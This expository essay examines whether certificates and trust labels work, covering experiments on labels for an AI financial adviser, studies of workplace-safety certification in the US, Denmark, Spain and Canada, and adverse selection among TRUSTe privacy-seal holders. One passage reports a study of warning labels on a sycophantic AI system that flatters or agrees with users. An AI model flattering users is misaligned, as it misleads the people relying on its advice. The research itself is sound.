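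Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany how much they trusted an online bank's adviser and how much of an imagined €100,000 inheritance they would let the adviser invest. They randomly assigned each participant to a certified human adviser or one of three versions of an AI called FinBot.

One group learned nothing about FinBot's quality. Another read that the AI laboratory of TÜV, a German inspection organisation best known for checking cars, had certified it. A third read that it had passed formal verification, meaning that a mathematical proof showed it would work correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, not only the cases tested. It could show, for example, that FinBot would never recommend a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk.

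| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

Neither assurance raised stated trust, but the median participant gave the verified FinBot €15,000 more than the FinBot with no assurance. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a label might influence what people do without their noticing. This would matter because most research on labels relies on what people say.

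The data don't establish that the assurances affected investment, though. If they had no effect, chance alone would produce differences in the averages at least this large more than half the time. The certificate didn't change the median, but the median is a poor guide because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, and a few people switching between them can move it a long way. The averages for the verified and unlabelled FinBots differ by only €4,300. Because the answers varied widely, a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more investment with verification. So verification might have a useful effect on investment, or none.

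People who trusted their adviser more invested more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the sums. But the assurances didn't produce that trust. Verification did raise how well people thought they understood FinBot, from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5. They had read only a few sentences about it, so this confidence may have been misplaced.

The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, even though participants also read that market conditions were partly responsible. A product without a certificate could therefore win more trust than a certified one if it had better luck.

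All the money was imaginary, so participants may not have cared much about the adviser's quality. The certificate also carried an unusually frank warning that it did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, so participants who took the warning seriously had little reason to trust the certified version more.

### Is there a trust tipping point?

Before Tausch and colleagues found no effect, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) had found that AI seals generally left trust unchanged, though trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Studies of seals on shopping websites have also had mixed results. Kim and colleagues found no effect on trust in 2008 but a positive effect in 2016.

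One proposed explanation is the "trust tipping point". In a randomised experiment with 240 people, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (*Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, 2020) found that a seal made a website seem more trustworthy only if its initial trustworthiness was below a certain level. Adam, Lins and colleagues later reported that certificates also didn't make people more likely to register with a site above that level.

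*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect differently, saying that labels help moderately trusted systems most and help less when trust is very high or very low. The original experiment found that seals stop working when trust is high, but it did not find that they fail when trust is very low.

In Scharowski and colleagues' results, the label raised trust by 9.1 points from a starting rating of 49 in high-stakes uses, and by 6.6 points from 67 in low-stakes ones. The larger gain in high-stakes uses seems to fit the tipping-point theory, but it may come from the scale instead, because a rating of 67 leaves less room to rise. The label closed 18% of the distance to 100 in high-stakes uses and 20% in low-stakes ones.

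The theory also doesn't easily explain why the studies disagree. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the unlabelled FinBot was 54, and trust in the competence of de Almeida and colleagues' unlabelled systems was about the same. Yet labels worked for those systems and not for FinBot, and they worked in the Swiss survey at both 49 and 67. No single threshold fits these results, and 54 is a moderate level of trust, near the middle of the scale. The conversion is crude because the questionnaires differed. Each product might also have its own threshold, but then the theory couldn't predict much about a new product.

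What participants read about the label looks like a better explanation. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, while Tausch and colleagues told theirs what the certificate did not ensure. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that research on web seals has often used well-known seals and presented them favourably. In their experiment with 757 people, participants who doubted a seal or its issuer were more likely to feel manipulated by the company displaying it, and they mistrusted the company more.

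Wording can matter even without a certificate. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording did not significantly affect how people judged three specific situations, but those who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent.

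### The label or the measurement

NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) suggests ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, as a model for AI. About 1,700 manufacturers take part voluntarily. The programme says a typical household can save about $450 a year on energy by choosing labelled products. However, that figure includes savings by households that would have bought the same products without the label.

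Suppose a refrigerator of a certain size must use no more than 400 kilowatt-hours a year to get an energy label. One model uses 399 and gets the label, another uses 401 and doesn't, and the shop displays both figures. Buyers who read the figures would treat the two as practically identical, so if the labeled model sells much better at the same price, buyers are responding to the label.

As with any single pass mark, a manufacturer gains nothing by going from 399 to 300 if buyers look only for the label, but every improvement can bring in sales if they read the figure. If a label printed the share of emergencies that Larkspur's assistant missed, Larkspur could likewise gain sales by cutting it from 2% to 1%, but only if clinics understood the number.

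Even people who work with AI can misunderstand a label. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, mostly software developers and engineers, and showed them labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The labels rated two image-recognition models on accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness, which here meant resistance to small, deliberate changes in an image. One interviewee thought robustness meant that a model rarely makes things up. Others couldn't tell how the separate ratings produced the overall grade.

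The labels seemed to direct the interviewees' attention. When they discussed in general what they needed from AI, they talked mostly about whether it gave good results. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. They had just seen an energy rating, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change. But it suggests that the designers of an AI label can influence which risks buyers think about, and that buyers may neglect the risks it leaves out.

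Lins, Becker and colleagues found, in *A Design Theory for Certification Presentations*, that seals increased trust more when they came with clear details of what the certificate covered. But these details can't give buyers the kind of feedback that ENERGY STAR buyers get from their electricity bills. A clinic may learn that Larkspur's assistant missed an emergency only after a patient is harmed, or may not learn it at all.

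### Consumers and corporate buyers

None of these experiments on AI labels had participants spend their own money, so they can't show what a certificate is worth to a developer. Asking people how much labels matter to them is a poor substitute. Tausch and colleagues cite surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers rated certification as very important when choosing an adviser, but certifying FinBot had no detectable effect. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label, but respondents weren't told of any difference in price or quality, so they gave up nothing by agreeing.

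A better experiment would offer people a labelled and an unlabelled product at randomly varied prices and require them to buy the one they choose. If as many people chose the labelled product at $12 a month as chose the unlabelled one at $10, the label would be worth about $2 a month to the typical buyer.

Even that would measure the wrong people for Larkspur, because clinics, not patients, buy the assistant. A purchasing manager has more time to read a certificate, and Tausch and colleagues think specialist buyers might appreciate formal verification more than consumers. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees are closer to specialist buyers. They made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, such as narrowing down a list of models. But the head of one AI start-up preferred to test models himself, and nearly half the interviewees worried that a labelling authority might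 be biased or corrupt. The sample is probably skewed in favour of labels, since people volunteered in response to an advertisement about labels and five had already worked with one of the researchers.

If a company's rules require suppliers to have a safety certificate, its purchasing managers will reject those without one, whatever they think of the audit. Consumer experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a certificate helps a supplier sell to such companies.

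### When more trust leaves users worse off

A label can raise trust in qualities that nobody checked. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Its reliability criteria cover things such as keeping the service running. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy and feared it could lead to "blind trust". Yet in the survey the label raised trust in every use, including medical diagnosis, where patients most need accuracy. Similarly, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that a seal for a website's business and security practices led shoppers to expect better products.

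Whether this hurts anyone depends on how much people already trusted the system. Suppose Larkspur's assistant wrongly marks 20 of every 1,000 urgent messages as routine. A nurse who rereads 80% of the routine messages will catch about 16 of these and miss 4. If she rereads only half because of the label, she will miss about 10, even though the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed.

Now suppose another clinic has no assistant, and 30 of every 1,000 urgent messages wait too long because the staff are overworked. If the label persuades this clinic to buy the assistant, and its nurse also rereads half of the routine messages, the number falls to 10. A label that careless developers can get as easily as careful ones raises trust whether or not users were already too trusting, so the same unearned trust will harm patients at the first clinic and help those at the second.

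It is less clear whether labels change how much people rely on AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the opposite kind of label on 2,610 people, warning some that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users. The two strongest warnings reduced trust in the system's morals by 0.16–0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but did little to change how much its advice influenced people. If safety labels work the same way, the nurse might report more trust in Larkspur's assistant but still reread as many messages as before.

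## Are certified organisations safer, and did certification make them so?

Workplace safety is a good field for comparing certification with actual harm, because employers and insurers record injuries. Researchers can follow a workplace from before it was certified until years afterwards, which they can't do with the published insurance figures for Cyber Essentials. Several studies have found that certified workplaces are safer, but their findings differ on whether certification made them so.

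### A standard for safety procedures

Most of this research concerns OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that took effect in 1999. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) says that BSI published it after work by certification bodies from 15 countries. It required employers to identify hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well those controls worked. A warehouse might list reversing forklifts as a hazard, mark out separate walkways and keep a record of near misses.

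Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 is a management-system standard, so it sets no maximum injury rate. Its successor, ISO 45001, appeared in 2018 and has become the world's third most popular management-system standard.

Employers often had commercial reasons to apply for certification. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, mention that Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors asked suppliers for safety certificates. They also note that most firms already had their own safety systems, which were often effective. A certificate could change little at such a firm.

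### How researchers separate selection from treatment

Suppose some factories earn a safety certificate and similar factories don't. These are their injuries per 1,000 workers:

| Factories | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Uncertified | 50 | 45 | −10% |

In the later figures, the certified factories had a third fewer injuries than the uncertified ones. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the certified factories already had 20% fewer injuries before they held the certificate. Injuries also fell by 10% at the uncertified factories, perhaps because everyone was buying safer machines. If the certified factories had improved at the same rate, they would have had 36 injuries per 1,000 workers. They had 30, so the estimated treatment effect is a 17% reduction. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences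 and often report the result as a ratio, here 30/36 = 0.83, where 1 means no effect.

Researchers can choose the uncertified group by matching it to the certified one. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, studied a scheme in Ontario, Canada, that pays firms for completing safety topics. They paired each participant with a non-participant in the same industry with a similar size and injury claims history. The non-participants had no joining date, so the researchers gave each one a date drawn at random from the participants' dates. They compared the three years before that date with up to four years after it.

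Neither method removes hidden differences that change over time. For example, a factory might hire a manager who cares about safety and who both applies for the certificate and replaces the old machines. The benefit of the new machines would then look like an effect of certification.

The choice of baseline can cause the opposite error. Suppose a factory's injuries fall from 50 to 40 while it prepares for its first audit and then stay at 40. A researcher who uses the last year before certification as the baseline will find no effect, even if the factory improved only to pass the audit.

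### An American effect and a Danish non-effect

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used both methods. They obtained records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the largest certification bodies and linked them to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Certification then appears to have reduced their injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%.

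This is the best evidence that OHSAS 18001 certification made workplaces safer, but the sample is smaller than the 22-year period suggests. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* reports that the records covered just over 1,300 certifications from ten bodies, and BSI reports that the research focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. Both companies sell safety certificates, and BSI wrote that the study had "conclusively" proved the benefits of a safety standard. The study is not conclusive, because nobody assigned the certificates at random and some workplaces may have applied when they were about to improve anyway.

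*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared accidents from 2010 to 2018 at 805 Danish workplaces that adopted a certified safety system and 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. Two years before certification, the first group's risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower than the second's, and three years after certification it was 15% lower. The researchers also found no decrease when they counted all reportable accidents.

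The ratio for severe accidents therefore moved only from 0.86 to 0.85, and these figures are imprecise. A rough calculation that treats them as independent puts the change between 18% fewer severe accidents and 18% more. The study found no sign of a benefit after certification, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

Dyreborg and colleagues also offer two explanations for the early 14% gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit. If they improved while preparing, some or all of the gap would be an early effect of certification. Accident rates from five or six years before certification would help to decide between the explanations. If the gap was already 14% then, selection is probably the cause, but preparation is more likely if the gap grew as the audit approached.

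In the Danish study, the gap between certified and uncertified workplaces was 15% after certification, but nearly all of it was there two years earlier. Sivaraj and colleagues misread this gap as an effect of certification, listing the study among those with "comparable program effects" and giving its effect as a 15% reduction.

Danish certificates also brought an unusual exemption from regular visits by government safety inspectors, even for companies with many accidents, according to CPH Post's *Danish companies with high accident rates avoiding workplace inspections* (2016). The authority presumed that certified companies could solve their own problems. Certification therefore replaced one kind of outside check with another. If inspections prevent accidents, the flat result could mean that certification worked about as well as the inspections it replaced.

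*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces. On average, the certified ones reported more safety procedures and more specific preventive work. However, a small group of certified workplaces made considerably less effort than uncertified ones, and another small group had plenty of procedures but little prevention, which looks like symbolic adoption. The workplaces reported on their own efforts at one point in time, so the survey can't show whether certification increased those efforts.

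### Did dangerous firms apply in Spain?

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues analysed a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 were recorded as certified to OHSAS 18001. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

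Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant in this simple comparison, and certified firms had the higher death rate. This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap was by far the largest in mining and general manufacturing, where certified firms had 2.07 deaths per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 0.03. The researchers appear to have averaged the firms' individual rates, and that group included only about 170 certified firms. A single death at a certified firm with five employees would have raised their average by more than 1 death per 1,000 employees.

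The sign of adverse selection comes from a comparison of 51 industries. The share of certified firms was generally higher in industries with higher rates of minor and serious accidents, with correlations of about 0.62 for both. About 45% of construction firms were certified, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries face more pressure to look responsible, and that many may have adopted the standard for their image.

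Certification was more common in dangerous industries, but a town hall hiring a builder will compare builders with each other. Certified construction firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and uncertified ones had 186. Certified firms also had significantly fewer minor accidents in the chemical industry and in one other industrial group. They were larger as well, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents whether certified or not. After allowing for size and broad sector, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, size and sector together explained less than 5% of the variation.

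The survey can't show whether certification made firms safer, because it has no figures from before certification. It may also have counted too many firms as certified. Lo and colleagues cite 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009, about when the survey took place. The Spanish sample deliberately included many large firms, but even if every certified firm in it had at least 50 employees, the results would imply tens of thousands of certificates in Spain alone. The researchers checked answers against other records where they could, but some managers may still have confused OHSAS 18001 with another safety audit, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

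### Ontario's 28%

The Certificate of Recognition, or COR, is a Canadian scheme that began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s. An employer earns it by setting up a safety management system and passing an audit of it. In Ontario, buyers such as the City of Toronto and the transit agency Metrolinx require COR from contractors, a requirement much like the purchasing rules for Cyber Essentials.

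*Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 346 certified Ontario firms with 310 matched firms from 2009 to 2020. A lost-time injury is one that keeps the worker off work beyond the day it happens. The ratios below are difference-in-differences estimates.

| Type of injury | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
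| Lost-time | 0.72 | 0.63–0.84 |
| High-impact | 0.80 | 0.66–0.97 |
| No lost time | 1.00 | 0.92–1.08 |

Lost-time injuries fell by 28% relative to the matched firms, but injuries without lost time didn't change. The effect was strongest at larger firms and at those certified more recently. The researchers found no effect outside construction, and they warn that even the construction result may reflect selection they couldn't measure.

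The Infrastructure Health and Safety Association (IHSA), which runs COR in Ontario, describes the results less carefully. Its *28% safer workplaces with COR®* cites the first two results and omits the third. It also says certified firms have a 28% lower lost-time injury rate than others, but the 28% figure is the difference in how much the two groups' rates improved. ConstructConnect, a construction news site, reported that IHSA funded the study. The funding is no reason to distrust the published analysis, which includes the unflattering result, but it is a reason to read the paper rather than rely on IHSA's advertisement.

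### Fewer injuries or fewer days off?

A firm can lower its count of lost-time injuries without preventing any injuries. If a roofer sprains an ankle on Monday and returns on Tuesday to do paperwork, the sprain doesn't count as a lost-time injury. This needn't be dishonest, and it may suit the roofer.

Suppose the certified firms would otherwise have had 100 lost-time injuries and 200 without lost time. Applying Ontario's ratios gives 72 and 200. The firms might have prevented 28 lost-time injuries and none of the others. Or they might have prevented about 9% of both kinds and brought another 19 injured workers back the next day, so that their injuries counted as no lost time. Both explanations fit the figures. The total falls from 300 to 272 either way, so a more cautious estimate of the reduction would be about 9%. It would be smaller if injuries without lost time made up more of the total.

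Alberta's measure of "disabling injuries" comes close to such a total, since it includes both lost-time injuries and those after which the worker needed modified duties. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 matched ones, and estimated that certification reduced lost-time injuries by 14% but disabling injuries by only 3%. An earlier report on the same scheme, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), concluded that firms had achieved some of the reduction in lost-time injuries by offering more modified duties.

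Employers have a financial reason to do this. In Alberta, certified firms could get up to 20% off their insurance premiums if they kept claim costs below a target. In Ontario, the Institute for Work & Health's *Premium rates, work demands play role in whether injuries involve time loss* found that workers with similar injuries were more likely to be back at work the next day if their employer paid high premiums.

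Some employers may also hide injuries. Ontario's insurance board carries out about 300 audits a year to check for this, and The Safety Mag's *Concerns about claim suppression in Ontario* quotes a researcher who says more than half uncover new claims. The board aims these audits at high-risk employers, so the typical firm is probably more honest. Hidden claims would exaggerate the effect of COR only if firms hid more of them after certification than their matched counterparts did.

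Other results suggest that part of the improvement is real. High-impact injuries fell by 20% in Ontario, although the confidence interval runs from 3% to 34%. Serious injuries also fell in British Columbia, but claims for health care alone did not. McLeod thinks certified firms there may be better at controlling serious risks than minor ones, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016).

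Modified work is a less likely explanation for the American study's results. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification cut cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Those cases should have become more common if workplaces had mainly been moving injured people to lighter work. However, the workplaces supplied the data themselves, so they could still have under-reported injuries of every kind.

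### Why the estimates differ

The studies measured different things under different incentives:

| Study | Period | Incentive to join | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, United States | 1995–2016 | Demand from customers | All injury and illness cases | −20% |
| Dyreborg and colleagues, Denmark | 2010–2018 | Fewer inspections | Severe accidents | About 0 |
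| McLeod and Macpherson, Alberta | 2000–2015 | Lower premiums | Lost-time injuries | −14% |
| | | | Disabling injuries | −3% |
| Macpherson and McLeod, Ontario | 2009–2020 | Contracts | Lost-time injuries | −28% |
| | | | Injuries without lost time | 0 |
| Sivaraj and colleagues, Ontario | 2016–2024 | Payments for progress | Lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 | −9% to −11% |

The largest estimate is for lost-time injuries, the outcome that employers can most easily reduce without preventing accidents. But the choice of outcome can't fully explain the large estimates, because the American study covered all cases and still found a large effect.

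Firm size explains some of the variation. Ontario's certified construction firms are much larger than the provincial average. In Alberta, a simplified version of COR for firms with up to ten employees had little or no effect on injuries. Small firms' audit scores also clustered near 100%, which suggests that the audit was too easy to show differences between them. A large firm can assign someone to run the safety system all year, but the owner of a small firm may do the paperwork in an evening.

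The percentage reduction in injuries also depends on the starting rate. Ontario's construction firms had lower injury rates than those in western Canada, and McLeod told ConstructConnect that this could inflate the percentage. Preventing two injuries per 1,000 workers is a 10% reduction for a firm that starts with 20, and a 20% reduction for one that starts with 10. In the scheme that Sivaraj and colleagues studied, firms new to such programmes had 16% fewer lost-time injuries by the fourth year, while those with earlier experience showed no significant improvement. This would fit with certification mainly helping firms that lack the procedures.

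The results by industry are too inconsistent to rely on. In Ontario, COR seemed to work only in construction, while the payment scheme seemed to work in manufacturing but not in construction. Certification reduced lost-time injuries in transport by 20% in Alberta but had no effect on transport firms in British Columbia. Researchers who test many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

It isn't clear how well ISO 45001 works. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a 2021 survey to compare certified Korean workplaces with matched uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had a more safety-friendly internal environment but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. Like the Spanish study, this one measured workplaces at a single point in time, here only three years after the standard appeared. The certified workplaces could have been more dangerous when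 they applied and then improved to the level of the others.

### What carries over to AI

The American and Canadian studies make it plausible that certifying an organisation's procedures can improve its results, which is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001. But safety managers already know how to prevent many injuries, with measures such as saw guards that work even if the owner doesn't understand the standard. AI developers have fewer such measures, so following a procedure faithfully may achieve less.

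Certification can also change which risks an organisation works on. In *Making work environment auditable*, Hohnen and Hasle found that certified Danish safety systems had trouble with complex problems even when they complied with the standard, and that certification changed which topics they dealt with. Larkspur might similarly focus on the share of emergencies its assistant misses, which an auditor can easily check, and neglect whether nurses are gradually losing the habit of rereading the assistant's work.

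Canadian audit scores were more informative than the certificate alone. In British Columbia's construction industry, firms that scored 96–100% had lower injury rates than firms that barely passed with 80%. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, notably hazard assessment and incident investigation, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). A funder could ask AI developers for detailed audit results for the same reason. But it would at first have to guess which parts mattered, because researchers in Canada identified the useful parts by comparing scores with injuries.

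AI has no injury register like those these studies used. A compensation board has records of roughly how many people a firm employs and which of them made a claim. For Larkspur, someone would have to decide whether a missed emergency counts if the patient recovers, and whether to divide the total by messages, patients or clinics. A missed emergency can also go unnoticed, whereas many injured workers know they are hurt and have a reason to claim.

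Small samples would also be a problem. Even a simple comparison of two equally large groups would need about 350 incidents among uncertified developers and 280 among certified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. A study might find that many minor errors in a widely used product, but not that many rare disasters. There are also too few leading developers to match each certified one with a similar firm that isn't certified.

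A funder could still start collecting records when developers first apply, before they prepare for an audit, to capture any improvements they make while preparing. It should count minor incidents as well as serious ones. If Larkspur's grant depended only on the number of serious incidents, Larkspur would have a reason to call an incident minor, just as an Alberta employer has a reason to bring an injured worker back the next day.

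## When does a seal attract less trustworthy applicants?

The Spanish accident figures were only weak evidence of adverse selection. Better evidence comes from TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on many American websites in the 2000s. Popular sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

### What TRUSTe asked for

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit. Its seal was meant to assure visitors that a site handled personal information openly and gave them some choice over how it was used. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes how little a site had to do to get the seal. A site mostly assessed itself. It had to disclose what information it collected, take part in a complaints process and pay up to $7,999 a year. Some of the rules repeated existing obligations, such as federal law's requirement to let people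 unsubscribe from emails and the credit card networks' requirement to encrypt card numbers. No rule limited how many emails a site could send or stopped it from offering spyware, software that secretly monitors the user.

A spammer could meet these requirements about as easily as an honest shop, so the seal failed Spence's condition for an informative signal. Dubious sites also had more to gain from it.

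Edelman explains in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that dubious sites had more to gain from the seal, because visitors had seen it on dozens of legitimate sites and trusted it. eBay displayed the seal, but most people already knew eBay. Maxmoolah, a site that promised free gifts, needed strangers to give it their email addresses. When testers gave it one, they received 485 emails a week.

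The same could happen with AI. Suppose a label costs any developer $30,000. A famous, careful developer would gain only $20,000 from it because clinics already trust the company. An unknown, careless developer would gain $50,000, so only the careless one would apply.

### 50 sites out of 924

Edelman started with a list of about 529,000 popular websites from a large American internet provider and looked up which ones TRUSTe listed as members. He judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems entered a different email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. The systems also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

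He did the same for a competing privacy seal from BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau:

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. For TRUSTe, the figures were:

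- P(seal | trustworthy) = 874/516,183 = 0.17%
- P(seal | untrustworthy) = 50/13,198 = 0.38%

The second figure is 2.2 times the first, so by Bayes' rule the seal should multiply the odds that a site is untrustworthy by 2.2. Those odds start at about 1 to 39 and rise to about 1 to 17, the 5.4% in the table. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The site was still probably trustworthy, since about 19 in 20 certified sites were.

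Certified sites may have looked worse partly because they offered more features. A plain page with no forms or downloads can't send spam or install spyware, and its owner has little reason to buy a privacy seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, controlling for their popularity and whether their addresses ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse, but a rough calculation from his results suggests that they were now about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. Part of the original gap therefore seems to come from differences in the kinds of sites whose owners buy seals.

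Edelman suggests that dubious sites can profit for years from the reputation of a seal's early members, because some visitors are slow to learn that the seal is worthless. In theory, nobody would pay for the seal once visitors noticed. He checked TRUSTe's old membership lists against SiteAdvisor's recent ratings. Of the 1,467 members in January 2000, 1.8% were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. This fits his theory, though he had to assume that sites hadn't changed since 2000. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4%, apparently because it includes members that weren't on the list of popular sites.

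### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first.

The 12% rejection rate is compatible with adverse selection. At that rate, TRUSTe would have rejected about 126 applicants and certified 924. If all 126 were untrustworthy, then 176 of the 1,050 applicants (17%) were untrustworthy, including 50 that were certified. TRUSTe would have rejected most of the untrustworthy applicants but still certified a worse group than average, because so many untrustworthy sites applied.

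The claim that every site had to change is more important, because it concerns the effect of certification on the sites. Edelman's study shows which sites held seals, but it can't show that seals made sites worse, since he had no ratings from before the sites applied. Certification may have improved the sites that applied and still left them worse than average, as with the drivers who took a course to get an insurance discount. However, TRUSTe didn't say how large the changes were, and rewording a privacy policy would have counted.

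TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. Strictness alone can't explain the gap between certified and uncertified sites, because SiteAdvisor applied the same test to both. The objection about privacy is stronger. Edelman acknowledges that a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so his results don't show that members violated their privacy policies. He argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

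Edelman named four members with bad practices. TRUSTe replied that two of them, including Maxmoolah, had left the programme, and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal but was on the public list by mistake. Edelman pointed out that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months, and that the list also included six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts. Because he relied on TRUSTe's list, the listing error could have inflated his count. But even if all seven sites were among his 50, removing them would leave 43 of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

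Edelman disclosed that he also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company, and the study made SiteAdvisor's ratings look more useful than the seals they competed with. Ratings from a company he had no connection with would have been more convincing.

### A stricter seal with few members

BBBOnline attracted better sites than TRUSTe and had tougher requirements. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. The fee probably doesn't explain the difference, because BBBOnline charged up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe.

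Only 3 of BBBOnline's 287 members on the list were untrustworthy, when about 7 would be expected at the ordinary rate. A difference that small could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but his table shows a negative figure there, so BBBOnline's members did worse, though this difference wasn't significant either. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the study gives little reason to think the seal identified better sites than average. It does suggest that BBBOnline avoided the problem TRUSTe had.

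BBBOnline's strict privacy checks were slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to newcomers. The Bureau also ran a reliability seal, which had some 50,000 members, and examined each of them less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

The AI label in the earlier example could also end up with few members. The careless developer would stop applying if a tougher audit cost it another $25,000 to pass. But the careful developer would still lose $10,000 by getting the label, so neither would have it. To attract careful developers, the certifier would also have to make the label cheaper for them or more valuable, for instance by persuading a funder to require it.

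### Seals that nobody rechecked

A certifier can also let a good site keep its seal after the site's conduct gets worse. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also recertified companies that still described it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

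The FTC announced that TRUSTe had settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, prohibiting TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. In the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases. That is plausible, because if membership stayed near its 2006 level, about 11,000 reviews would have been due in those seven years, and TRUSTe would have missed roughly one in ten.

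The missed reviews can't explain Edelman's main result, because his membership data come from around the start of that period. But a site that expects nobody to check again has more reason to improve its practices for the first review and then return to the old ones.

### Polluters in Responsible Care

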